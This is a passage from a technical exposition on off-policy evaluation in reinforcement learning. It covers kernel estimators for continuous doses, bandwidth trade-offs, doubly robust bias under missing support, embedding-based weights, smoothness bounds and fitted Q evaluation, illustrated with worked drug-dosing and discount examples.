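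Tilting also does not remove the curse of horizon. If the process is a Markov decision process and the one-step and state ratios stay bounded, Kallus and Uehara's variance bound grows only with the square of the horizon. Without the Markov assumption, they prove that the error must grow exponentially if the tilted policy keeps differing from the logging policy at every step. The growth can be slow when the tilt is slight. Repeating the tilted policy from the table over 13 independent steps would leave an effective sample size of about 334 per 1,000 trajectories. Repeating the softmax policy would leave less information than one matching trajectory provides, in any log a hospital could collect.

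## Continuous actions: when the importance weight does not exist

The policies so far have chosen from a short list of actions, but drug doses, prices and motor commands can take any value in a range. With such actions, a deterministic target policy usually fails the support condition, even if the logging policy tries every part of the range. To evaluate the target, the analyst has to use records of nearby actions and assume that their rewards are similar to those of the target's actions.

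### Why no recorded dose matches

Suppose a trial gave 1,000 similar patients a drug, with doses drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 10 mg. At a dose of a milligrams, the true probability of success is

μ(a) = 0.8 − 0.02 × (a − 5)²

which is 0.8 at 5 mg and falls to 0.3 at either end of the range. The target policy is "always 5 mg".

The log covers the range evenly, but the probability that a patient received any exact dose, such as 5 mg, is zero. The propensity of a continuous action is therefore a probability density, here 0.1 per milligram. The policy "always 5 mg" has no density because it puts all its probability on a single point. The importance weight would be the ratio of the two densities, so it does not exist. If the analyst applies the rule for discrete actions anyway, no record matches and the IPS estimate is 0, as it was for "always D".

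*Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) states the support condition for continuous actions as absolute continuity, which means that any set of actions with positive probability under the target must also have positive probability under the logging policy. The condition fails here because the set containing only 5 mg has probability 1 under the target and 0 under the logging policy. A different logging policy would rarely help. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies*, note that a policy can give positive probability to at most countably many exact actions, while the target's dose may vary continuously, for example with a patient's weight.

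As with D, the records alone do not determine the target's value, since a success rate of 0.1 at exactly 5 mg and nowhere else would produce the same kind of log. Nobody expects a drug to behave like that, so the methods below explicitly assume that the mean reward changes smoothly with the dose.

### Borrowing from nearby doses

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, replace the target's single dose with a narrow window of doses around it. If a*(x) is the dose that the target would give in situation x, their estimate is

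V_K = (1/n) Σ_i K_h(a_i − a*(x_i)) × r_i / π_b(a_i | x_i), where K_h(u) = K(u / h) / h

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each record, find the difference between the recorded dose and the dose that the target would have given the same patient.
2. Turn this difference into a measure of closeness with the kernel K, a symmetric function that integrates to 1. The bandwidth h sets the width of the window.
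3. Divide by the logging density at the recorded dose, so that doses the logging policy favoured do not count too heavily.
4. Multiply by the reward, and average over all the records.

The simplest kernel is flat, with K(u) = 1/2 for u between −1 and 1 and K(u) = 0 elsewhere. With h = 1 mg, every patient who received between 4 and 6 mg has a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the others have weight 0. If 200 patients received a dose in this range and 159 of them recover, the estimate is 159 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.795.

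Averaging over the window makes the infinite density ratio finite. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) gives a general formula for a single action dimension. If the logging density is at least c, a window of radius σ gives a ratio of about 1/(2σc), which is 5 in this example.

This is a form of softening, since the estimate is unbiased for a stochastic policy that draws its dose uniformly between 4 and 6 mg. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020) likewise connects a Gaussian kernel to adding Gaussian noise to a deterministic policy. Unlike softening over a list of treatments, this kind of softening moves probability only to similar actions.

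### Choosing the width of the window

A wider window includes more patients, but their doses are farther from the target's. The table shows the effect for "always 5 mg" with 1,000 records.

| Bandwidth h | Expected records in window | Weight of each | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mg | 20 | 50 | −0.0001 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 mg | 100 | 10 | −0.002 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
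| 1 mg | 200 | 5 | −0.007 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 2 mg | 400 | 2.5 | −0.027 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| 3 mg | 600 | 1.67 | −0.060 | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| 4 mg | 800 | 1.25 | −0.107 | 0.020 | 0.108 |

At h = 0.1 mg, the weights and the number of usable records are the same as for "always C" in the earlier example.

The bias comes from the curvature of the reward. Close to the target's dose,

μ(a* + hu) ≈ μ(a*) + hu μ′(a*) + (h²u²/2) μ″(a*)

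The slope term cancels over a symmetric window because the contributions from doses above and below a* are equal and opposite. The curvature term leaves a bias of about (h²/2) × κ × μ″(a*), where κ is the average of u² under the kernel. For the flat kernel κ is 1/3, and the curvature of this dose curve is −0.04, so the bias is −h²/150. Doubling the bandwidth quadruples the bias.

The variance is about

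(1/(nh)) × ∫K(u)² du × E[r² | a*] / π_b(a*)

or 4/(nh) in the example. It falls as the window widens, and it is high if the logging policy rarely chose doses near the target's. Adding the squared bias gives a mean squared error of about h⁴/22,500 + 4/(nh), which is smallest at

h = (22,500 / n)^(1/5)

The best bandwidth is about 1.9 mg for 1,000 records and 1.2 mg for 10,000, with typical errors of 0.045 and 0.019. Kallus and Zhou show that, in general, the best bandwidth shrinks as n^(−1/5) and the resulting mean squared error as n^(−4/5). For a stochastic target with good overlap, the mean squared error shrinks as 1/n. Halving the typical error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many records for the deterministic target, compared with four times for the stochastic one.

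In practice the curvature is unknown, so Kallus and Zhou estimate it and the other constants from the log, then put them into the formula for the best bandwidth. Another method, SLOPE, estimates the policy's value at several bandwidths and chooses the largest one whose estimate is statistically compatible with those at all smaller bandwidths.

Self-normalisation helps here too. The best bandwidth in the example is then about 1.35 mg, and the typical error falls from 0.045 to 0.028.

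### Why bins and edges cause trouble

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (2025) prefers the kernel estimator to dividing the doses into bins and using the methods for discrete actions, because binning loses information. The worse problem with binning is that the target's dose may lie near the edge of its bin. Suppose the target is "always 7.9 mg", which has a true value of 0.632. The average success rate in the bin from 6 to 8 mg is 0.713, because nearly all of its doses are lower and therefore better. A window of the same width, centred on 7.9 mg, has an average of 0.625. The error from the bin is about twelve times as large because the effect of the slope cancels only when the window is centred on the target's dose.

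The same thing happens at the upper end of the range. For "always 10 mg", which has a true value of 0.3, half of a 1 mg window lies above 10 mg, where there are no records, and the expected estimate is only 0.197. Kallus and Zhou restore the missing weight by dividing by the share of the kernel that lies inside the range. This raises the estimate to 0.393, which is too high because the window now covers only doses below 10 mg, and their values are higher on average.

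Kallus and Zhou treat outcomes as losses to be minimised, so doses far from any in the log look perfect because their estimated loss is 0. They suggest searching for the best policy with a penalty on those whose estimates vary widely.

In Kallus and Zhou's simulations, with 10 to 300 records, the kernel estimate approached the true value, while an estimate with ten bins remained biased and had a higher variance. They also used data on patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely from person to person. Nobody knows how each patient would have responded to other doses, so they simulated the logged doses and defined the loss by the distance from the patient's final therapeutic dose. A linear dosing rule learned with the kernel estimator had an average loss of 10.2, compared with 11.0 for the direct method, 11.7 for giving everyone the mean dose, and 8.9 for the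 best linear rule. This is evidence that the estimates can guide the search for a policy, which does not require each estimate to be accurate.

### Adding a reward model

Kallus and Uehara combine the window with a model of the rewards, r̂. One of their doubly robust estimators for single decisions is

V_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ ∫ r̂(x_i, a) K_h(a − a*(x_i)) da + K_h(a_i − a*(x_i)) × (r_i − r̂(x_i, a_i)) / π_b(a_i | x_i) ]

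The integral is the model's prediction for the whole window, and the records inside the window are used to correct it. The models are fitted on each half of the log and applied to the other half, and the two results are averaged.

Another version avoids the integral by using the model's prediction and the logging density at the target's exact dose. It has an extra bias if the reward and the logging density both have a nonzero slope at that dose. Suppose the reward rises with the dose and doctors give high doses more often than low ones. The window then contains more high-dose patients than low-dose ones, and this version does not correct for the imbalance.

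The reward model reduces the variance because the leading term contains the variance of the reward instead of its mean square. For "always 5 mg" these are 0.16 and 0.8, so the variance falls by a factor of about five. Self-normalisation achieves the same reduction in this example, where all patients are alike. If patients differ, a good reward model can also remove the variation between them.

Kallus and Uehara show that the estimator still achieves the n^(−4/5) rate even with fairly inaccurate models, as long as the errors of the reward model and the estimated logging density both shrink faster than n^(−1/5). With the same reward model, the direct method has a guaranteed rate of only about n^(−2/5). For 10,000 records, ignoring constants, these rates give mean squared errors of 0.0006 and 0.025.

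A reward model does not restore the 1/n rate. Kallus and Uehara conjecture that no estimator can improve on n^(−4/5) under only this much smoothness. Haußmann and colleagues have since proved a similar limit for learning a policy. With one action dimension and comparable smoothness, no learner can guarantee that its loss shrinks faster than n^(−2/5), which is also the rate for the kernel estimator's typical error. The conjecture is plausible but still unproved, because their theorem does not cover evaluation.

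### Sequences of doses

If the analyst multiplies the weights over H steps, a trajectory counts only if its dose falls in the window at every step. The share of such trajectories shrinks as h^H, so the variance is of order 1/(nh^H), while the bias is still of order h². Balancing the variance against the squared bias gives a bandwidth of order n^(−1/(H+4)) and a mean squared error of order n^(−4/(H+4)).

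Kallus and Uehara also derive estimators with marginalised weights, which replace the product of past weights with state ratios. These estimators need only the current dose to be in the window, so the rate returns to n^(−4/5). The table leaves out constants, so it compares rates and does not predict errors.

| Target and weights | Mean squared error shrinks as | At n = 10,000 | Square root | Data needed to halve the typical error |
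|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, good overlap | n^(−1) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 4 times |
| Deterministic, one decision | n^(−4/5) | 0.0006 | 0.025 | 5.7 times |
| Deterministic, 5 steps, cumulative | n^(−4/9) | 0.017 | 0.13 | 23 times |
| Deterministic, 13 steps, cumulative | n^(−4/17) | 0.11 | 0.34 | 362 times |
| Deterministic, 13 steps, marginalised | n^(−4/5) | 0.0006 | 0.025 | 5.7 times |

For a stochastic target, a long horizon can make the error of cumulative weighting exponentially larger, but the error still shrinks as 1/n. For a deterministic target with continuous actions, the error shrinks more slowly than 1/n. With 10,000 trajectories of 13 steps and uniformly distributed doses, the window would have to cover about half of the dose range for even one trajectory to stay inside it throughout, and an average over a window that wide gives little information about a particular dose.

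With continuous actions, marginalised weighting requires a logging density that does not approach zero, in addition to the Markov property and bounded state ratios. The bound on its mean squared error grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon from 13 to 26 steps could multiply the bound by 16.

The experimental evidence is limited. Kallus and Uehara ran a simple 20-step simulation with 200 to 800 trajectories. They measured errors in the gradient of the policy's value, which indicates how to improve the policy, rather than errors in the value itself. One marginalised estimator was far more accurate than the rest. The other was slightly less accurate than its cumulative counterpart, possibly because its state ratios were harder to estimate.

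### Several actions at once

An action can have several dimensions, as when a doctor chooses the doses of two drugs together or a robot controls several joints. With d action dimensions, the window has a volume proportional to h^d, so the best mean squared error for a single decision shrinks as n^(−4/(d+4)). The rate for one decision with five action dimensions is the same as for five one-dimensional decisions with cumulative weights.

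An ordinary kernel gives the same weight to all logged actions that are equally far from the target's action, whatever their direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Local Metric Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions*, learn the shape of the window in each situation. They fit a neural network to the rewards and calculate how sharply its predictions curve around the target's action. The window is narrow in directions where the reward curves sharply and wide where it barely curves. Its volume stays the same, so the variance should change little. This approach suits problems with many dimensions, where bias accounts for most of the error at the best bandwidth.

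For example, suppose the reward curves downwards 16 times as sharply with drug 1 as with drug 2. The best window is half as wide as before for drug 1 and twice as wide for drug 2. It covers the same area, but the leading bias falls by 53%. If the reward curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, the right shape can cancel the leading bias completely. This cannot happen at a peak, where the reward does not curve upwards in any direction. A well-optimised policy usually aims for a peak.

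Lee and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems with two action dimensions and on the warfarin data with an irrelevant second dose added. It reduced the mean squared error in most cases and usually did better than the reward model that supplied the curvature. In a test with up to 20 dimensions, most of them irrelevant, the learned shape raised the variance but reduced the bias enough to lower the total error.

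Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to sequences of actions in *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*. Fitted Q evaluation normally relies on a predicted value for the target policy's next action, which may be unlike any action in the log. Their method predicts values only for recorded actions and gives more weight to steps whose recorded next action was close to the target's. They tested it on a pendulum with one irrelevant action dimension and on five simulated robots, with 500,000 to a million recorded steps per task. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

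| Task | Fitted Q evaluation | Window, ordinary shape | Window, learned shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.126 | 0.250 | 0.115 |
| Hopper | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.637 | 2.549 | 2.080 |
| Walker2d | 241.3 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Ant | 3.219 | 2.255 | 1.800 |
| Humanoid | 8.860 | 0.293 | 0.246 |

The learned shape reduced the error by 16% to 54%, but most of the improvement over fitted Q evaluation came from using the window at all. HalfCheetah is the exception. Lee and colleagues suggest that its values may change slowly with the action, which would make predictions for unrecorded actions fairly safe.

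These results used a known logging policy. On six other data sets, Lee and colleagues had to estimate the logging density, and learning the shape made little difference. It reduced the error by at most 9% and slightly increased it on two of the data sets.

### When nearby doses have different effects

To derive their error formulas, Kallus and Zhou assume that the outcome distribution is twice differentiable in the dose and that the logging density is once differentiable. They also assume that the logging density at the target's dose stays above some positive minimum for almost every patient and that, as with discrete actions, no hidden cause affects both the dose and the outcome.

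Moderate departures from smoothness slow the method's convergence but don't prevent it. In Kallus and Zhou's simulation, the loss is proportional to the 1.5 power of the distance from the best dose, which has infinite curvature at the target's dose. The bias then shrinks as h^1.5 instead of h², but the estimate still approached the true value. If the reward has a sharp corner at the target's dose, the bias shrinks only in proportion to h, and the best mean squared error shrinks as n^(−2/3).

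The bias is much larger near a threshold. Suppose the drug succeeds 80% of the time at doses up to 6 mg, but only 20% of the time above that because it becomes toxic. The target policy gives 5.9 mg. With a bandwidth of 1 mg, 45% of the window lies in the toxic range, so the expected estimate is 0.53 instead of 0.8. The curvature at 5.9 mg is zero, so the formula for the best bandwidth gives the widest possible window, even though the threshold is only 0.1 mg away. A policy designed to give the largest safe dose will often choose doses just below the threshold.

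Comparing estimates at several bandwidths can reveal the problem. With self-normalisation and 1,000 records, a typical 95% interval would be 0.62 to 0.98 at h = 0.1 mg and 0.46 to 0.60 at h = 1 mg. The intervals do not overlap, so the wider window must include doses with different effects.

If the target gives exactly 6 mg, half of the window is toxic at every bandwidth. The estimate approaches 0.5 however long the log is, although the true value is 0.8. An analyst who knows about the threshold can use only the doses below it. An analyst who doesn't may find it with a method that looks for jumps. Lee and colleagues describe one called deep jump learning, which divides the range into intervals within which expected rewards are similar, using short intervals where the reward curves sharply. It works only for a single action dimension.

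Analysts can also assume more about the reward curve than smoothness. Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026), in *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*, assume that the expected reward for each customer is a combination of a few chosen functions of the price, such as a straight line. If that assumption is right, the estimate is unbiased even for prices that the insurer has never charged. The method reduced the variance considerably in a simulated travel insurance market. For instance, if the reward is linear in the price and the log contains only the prices 100 and 110, the reward at 120 is twice the reward at 110, minus the reward at 100. Because the reward at 100 has a negative weight, this estimate is no longer the value of any softened policy. If customers start to leave at 115, the linear assumption fails, but the log has no prices above 110 that would show this.

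## Predicting the rewards the log does not show

The log contains no reward for D, so any estimate for "always D" requires an assumption. The analyst may assume that a model fitted to the other actions also holds for D, that D works like other actions with the same features, or that rewards change only gradually between similar actions or situations. The weakest assumption is that rewards lie between known limits. These assumptions give different answers for D, and the log cannot show which is right. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) similarly concludes for policy learning that, if the logging policy lacks full support, the data do not in general identify the best policy without an assumption that links the rewards of different actions.

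### Where double robustness ends

Evaluators usually predict the missing rewards with a model fitted to the log. Suppose actions A, B, C and D are discounts of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% on a subscription, and the reward is 1 if the customer renews. The renewal rates for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which lie on a straight line. A linear model therefore fits the rates in a long log almost perfectly and predicts 0.8 for D. The true rate for D is 0.5, perhaps because a steep discount makes customers suspicious. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the error, because those records do not contain D either.

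The doubly robust estimator cannot correct this error. To see why, Sachdeva and colleagues separate the supported actions from the unsupported ones, U(x):

V_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_{a not in U(x_i)} π(a | x_i) r̂(x_i, a) + w_i (r_i − r̂(x_i, a_i)) ]

+ (1/n) Σ_i Σ_{a in U(x_i)} π(a | x_i) r̂(x_i, a)

Only supported actions appear in the log. With correct propensities, the expected correction in situation x is therefore

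E[w (r − r̂) | x] = Σ_{a not in U(x)} π(a | x) [ μ(x, a) − r̂(x, a) ]

This cancels the model's predictions for the supported actions and leaves their true mean rewards. Nothing cancels the predictions on the second line, so the bias is

E[V_DR] − V(π) = E_x [ Σ_{a in U(x)} π(a | x) (r̂(x, a) − μ(x, a)) ]

If the model predicts 0 for everything, the estimator's bias equals that of IPS. The estimator needs either correct propensities or a correct model for supported actions, but for unsupported actions it needs a correct model even when the propensities are known exactly.

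For "always D", every weight is 0 and every record contributes the prediction of 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 however long the log is. This is 0.3 too high, yet the usual standard error is 0 because all the contributions are equal. If another model predicts 0.8 for both C and D, the estimate for "always C" still centres on the true value of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.12, because about 20 records of C correct the prediction. With the same model, the estimate for a target that takes C with probability 0.1 and D with probability 0.9 centres on 0.78 instead of 0.51. The records of C remove the model's error for C, but its error for D remains and adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the estimate.

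A model can still be useful for actions slightly outside the range of the log. In their simulated insurance market, Günther and colleagues got reliable estimates for prices just beyond the historical range. The estimates were less accurate for large discounts and surcharges, where caps in the simulation broke the roughly quadratic relationship the method relied on.

### Three remedies and how they performed

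Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn a policy from a log with gaps. The first is to restrict the actions. This sets the probability of every unsupported action to 0 and rescales the others:

π̄(a | x) = π(a | x) / Σ_{a' not in U(x)} π(a' | x)

For a softmax policy over A, B, C and D, this removes D. For the policy "always D", it gives 0/0, so the analyst would have to pick a substitute action. The system also has to compute the old logging policy's probabilities every time it acts, which takes a lot of computation after several rounds of logging and retraining.

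Another remedy, reward extrapolation, adds an assumed reward for each unsupported action to the IPS estimate. The assumed reward can be a regression model's prediction or, more cautiously, the lowest possible reward. The cautious version gives "always D" the worst possible score however the analyst codes success and failure, whereas plain IPS could give it the best score, depending on the coding.

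The remaining remedy is to consider only policies whose support divergence is at most some limit κ. The analyst can enforce this limit through the average importance weight and needs to know nothing about the logging policy beyond the recorded propensities. "Always D" has a support divergence of 1, so any limit below 1 excludes it.

Only extrapolation estimates the reward the original target policy would receive. Tamano notes that redefining the policy to fit the log may be desirable, but the resulting estimate is for a different policy.

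Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on the image and credit-card logs that had shown the bias of IPS. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. An action was a choice of class, and the reward was 1 if the choice was correct. The initial logging policy was correct 57% of the time. For the credit-card data, they treated 20 of the 28 features as the situation and the other eight as the rewards of eight actions. They trained neural-network policies on the logs and tested the policies on data that showed the reward of every action.

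Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. Extrapolating with a regression model tended to do better than assuming the lowest reward. Restricting the policies and the doubly robust estimator both did well on both data sets, but the doubly robust estimator did well because its reward model was good. When Sachdeva and colleagues trained the reward model on fewer and fewer of the input features, the policies learned with the direct method, regression extrapolation and the doubly robust estimator all became much less accurate. Restricting the policies uses no reward model, so its results did not change.

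A team that restricts the policies still has to decide how strict to be. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a rule called MinSup, which assumes that unsupported actions earn about as much as the actions the log contains least often. In the running example, the rarest logged action is C, so MinSup would value "always D" at about 0.6. The rule worked well on the images. With 81% of the actions unsupported, it led to an accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 85.2% for the ideal setting and 83.5% for a choice based on the lowest reward. (The paper labels these figures error rates, but the ideal setting has the highest one.)

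Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting which policies are considered, especially if the reward model may be wrong. That is good advice for a team that wants a better policy and does not mind which one, but it doesn't help if the team has to know what "always D" would earn. Their experiments also measured the quality of learned policies rather than the accuracy of estimates.

### Support for features instead of actions

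An analyst often knows something about an action that the log lacks, such as a film's genre or a product's category. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, use this knowledge to compute the weights. They call the description e of an action its embedding, and their estimator is marginalised IPS, or MIPS:

V_MIPS = (1/n) Σ_i [ p(e_i | x_i, π) / p(e_i | x_i, π_b) ] r_i

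Here p(e | x, π) is the probability that the target's action has embedding e in situation x, and p(e | x, π_b) is the same probability for the logging policy. MIPS is unbiased if the logging policy gives positive probability to every embedding that the target's actions can have, and if an action affects the reward only through its embedding. Saito and Joachims call the second condition "no direct effect".

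Suppose D shares a category with one other action in the running example. MIPS then estimates D's reward from the records of that action.

| D shares a category with | Weight of a matching record | Expected estimate for "always D" | Standard error, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.43 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| B | 3.57 | 0.5 | 0.039 |
| C | 50 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| No other action | undefined | 0 | appears to be 0 |

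The estimate is correct if D shares a category with B, because D and B happen to have the same mean reward. If D's mean reward were 0.9, the table would not change. The estimate depends on the choice of categories, and the log contains no data that could test that choice for D.

An action's embedding can also vary at random, for example when one feature is a price that an algorithm sets. In an example from Saito and Joachims with three actions and three embeddings, the log lacks one action, but the other two produce all three embeddings. A deterministic target that always took the missing action would have weights of only 0.83, 0.56 and 2 under the probabilities in the example.

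More detailed embeddings make it more plausible that the action has no direct effect, but fewer logged actions then share an embedding with the target's action. If every action has its own embedding, MIPS is the same as IPS and D is again unsupported. Coarser embeddings reduce the variance and can increase the bias. Saito and Joachims therefore use SLOPE, which also chooses bandwidths for continuous actions, to decide which features to leave out.

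One test of MIPS used simulated data and a nearly deterministic target, which took the best action about 95% of the time. With 10,000 records, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.38 times that of MIPS when there were 10 actions and 12.38 times when there were 5,000. In another test, the log lacked up to 900 of 1,000 actions. This did not affect MIPS when it used the true weights. With estimated weights, its error rose further above that of the true-weight version as more actions were missing, but it was still mostly more accurate than IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator.

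One likely reason is the standard way of estimating the weights, which averages the ordinary importance weights of the logged actions that share an embedding. If D shares a category with B, B is the only logged action in that category. "Always D" never takes B, so the average weight and the estimate are both 0, as with plain IPS. If the categories are known, the analyst can avoid this by computing each category's probability directly. For harder cases, Saito and Joachims suggest training a classifier to estimate the ratio.

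They also used 100,000 records from a fashion website with 240 items. MIPS with automatic feature selection was more accurate than IPS in about 80% of runs. Without the selection, it was about as accurate as IPS. The logging policy chose items uniformly at random, so the test did not include missing support.

*Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes action embeddings from the intermediate outputs of a trained reward model, so the analyst does not have to define them. For an action with no recorded rewards, the embedding would still have to come from other information about the action.

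Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, apply a related idea to policies whose actions are text, such as supportive replies in an online forum. Hardly any reply occurs twice, so they train a model to sort the replies into a few types. For each situation, they learn which type works best among those the old system produces often enough. To act, the new policy draws replies from the old system until one has the chosen type. The delivered replies then have the same distribution as the logged replies of that type, so the type's average reward applies even if individual replies have different effects. In the running example, this method could choose the category that B and D share, but it would always deliver B, so it needs no assumption about D.

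### Bounds from known limits on the reward

Analysts can also report the range of values consistent with the log. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, argues that a range is the correct answer when support is missing and should not be seen as a weakness of the method.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, divide the target's value into a part the log identifies and a part it does not. Write V_S for the reward the target earns from supported actions:

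V_S = E_x [ Σ_{a not in U(x)} π(a | x) μ(x, a) ]

If mean rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then

V_S + r_min × δ(π) ≤ V(π) ≤ V_S + r_max × δ(π)

where δ(π) is the support divergence. For "always D" with rewards between 0 and 1, V_S is 0 and δ is 1, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. For the target that takes C with probability 0.1 and D with probability 0.9, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.96. Sampling error in V_S widens these intervals, but a longer log can reduce only that part of the width. Unlike the IPS estimate, the interval does not depend on how the analyst codes the rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the interval for "always D" is −1 to 0.

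Khan and colleagues narrow the interval by assuming that an action's mean reward changes gradually from one situation to the next:

| μ(x, a) − μ(x', a) | ≤ L × distance(x, x')

L limits how fast the reward can change between situations. If the log supports action a in situation x' but not in x, the reward for a in x lies between μ(x', a) − L × distance(x, x') and μ(x', a) + L × distance(x, x'). The analyst uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit over all the supported situations.

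For example, suppose doctors sometimes give a drug to patients up to the age of 70 but never to older ones, and the drug succeeds 60% of the time at every age up to 70. The target policy gives it to everyone, and 20% of the patients are aged between 70 and 80, spread evenly. Patients up to 70 contribute 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the overall success rate, and older patients contribute between 0 and 0.2, so the worst-case interval is 0.48 to 0.68. If the success rate changes by at most 0.02 per year of age, the older patients' average success rate is between 0.5 and 0.7, which narrows the interval to 0.58 to 0.62.

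This cannot help with D, because the log lacks D in every situation, but an assumption about similar actions can. Suppose the renewal rate changes by at most 0.02 for each percentage point of discount. D's discount is 10 points larger than C's, so its renewal rate lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The linear model's prediction of 0.8 is therefore the highest value this assumption allows. With a limit of 0.03 per point, the interval is 0.3 to 0.9. The limit cannot be below 0.02, because the logged rates for A, B and C already differ by that much per point, but the log doesn't determine how much higher it should be.

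Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on a log with four actions, which they built from data about yeast proteins, removing every propensity below 0.05. With 10,000 records and L = 3, their intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 96.9% of trials, compared with 99.2% for the worst-case intervals. With L = 1 the method gave no intervals, because the fitted rewards changed faster within the log than this limit allows. The log can therefore be used to rule out an L that is too small for the supported situations.

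A second test used clicks on news articles on Yahoo's front page. The logging policy showed only promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, and the target policies showed all the articles to some of those users. Predictions from a reward model alone overestimated the targets' values. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds for a target that took unsupported actions in 16.8% of visits, and 91.5% narrower for a target that took them in 4.3% of visits.

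Khan and colleagues suggest finding the largest L at which the target still meets the requirement, and then judging whether that L is plausible, rather than fixing L in advance. In the Yahoo data, for example, one target was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5% if L was at most 0.5. The method is less useful with many features, because most situations are then far from any supported one. The estimated bounds also converge slowly. With five features, halving their typical error could take 128 times as many records.

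*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) uses a similar smoothness limit for policies that shift each patient's treatment. It reports intervals even where the log has a few relevant records. More data would eventually determine the value there, but the method is designed to rely only on regions with plenty of records.

Two policies can sometimes be compared without an assumption about D. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) points out that an unsupported action cancels out of the difference if both policies choose it with equal probability in each situation. Suppose one policy takes D with probability 0.9 and C otherwise, while another takes D with probability 0.9 and B otherwise. Each policy's value has an interval 0.9 wide, but the difference between them is exactly 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.01. This cancellation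 cannot help to show that a new policy is better than the logging policy, because the logging policy never takes an unsupported action.

### Fitted Q evaluation

For sequences of decisions, the usual way to predict missing rewards is fitted Q evaluation, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. It learns a function Q̂_t(s, a) that predicts the total reward from step t onwards if the patient is in state s, receives action a, and then follows the target policy. For a deterministic target and a horizon of H steps, it works backwards:

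1. Fit Q̂_H to the rewards that follow the recorded states and actions at the last step.
2. For each record at step H − 1, take the recorded next state s′ and look up the target's action there, π(s′). Use Q̂_H to predict its value.
3. Add this prediction to the record's own reward. Fit Q̂_(H−1) to the sums, r + Q̂_H(s′, π(s′)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier step, and then average Q̂_1(s_1, π(s_1)) over the starting states.

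Each repetition of steps 2 and 3 is a backup. The method uses no importance weights and ignores the action that the doctors took in s′, so it can still use a trajectory after the doctors' actions depart from the target policy. This keeps the variance low. Fitted Q evaluation ranked policies best in Tang and Wiens's sepsis simulator, where the log supported every action.

When doctors never give π(s′) in state s′, the prediction in step 2 is an extrapolation. A stochastic target averages over several predictions, weighting each error by the action's probability. A deterministic target relies on one prediction for each next state. If it often chooses treatments that doctors never use, every backup includes such extrapolations. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and warn that the estimated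 values "may be arbitrarily poor" without the relevant data.

The errors also spread to actions that the log covers well. Suppose 20% of the patients who receive a common treatment become severely ill. The target policy would give them a drug that doctors never use in that state, and the model predicts a survival rate of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.4. Fitted Q evaluation then overestimates the value of the common treatment by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, no matter how many patients in the log received it.

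*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this in Q-learning, where each backup uses the highest predicted value and so tends to pick overestimates. Fitted Q evaluation follows a fixed target policy and takes no maximum. But many deterministic target policies come from Q-learning on the same log, so they may already favour actions whose values a similar model overestimates. Evaluating them with such a model could repeat the overestimates.

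*SMAC* (2026) lists the common defences in offline learning: keeping the policy close to the data, restricting which actions the backups can use, and lowering the predicted values of unseen actions. These methods help to find a safer policy, but they cannot be used to determine the value of a target policy that takes unseen actions.

### When the errors multiply

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove that errors can grow exponentially as they pass back through the steps. They study linear models, which predict values as a weighted sum of d features of the state and action. The result holds even when the value of every policy is exactly linear in the features and the log covers the features as evenly as possible. Under these conditions, ordinary regression would be accurate for a single decision with a moderate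 number of records, but any method may need on the order of (d/2)^H records for H steps, whether the target is stochastic or deterministic.

At each step, the proof uses d/2 ordinary states, which the log covers evenly, and one special state, which the log never contains. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features under one action, divided by √(d/2). A linear model therefore predicts a value for the special state that is √(d/2) times the average for the ordinary states under that action. The same action leads from every ordinary state to the special state at the next step, so the backup for the previous step uses the enlarged prediction, which is enlarged again for that step's special state.

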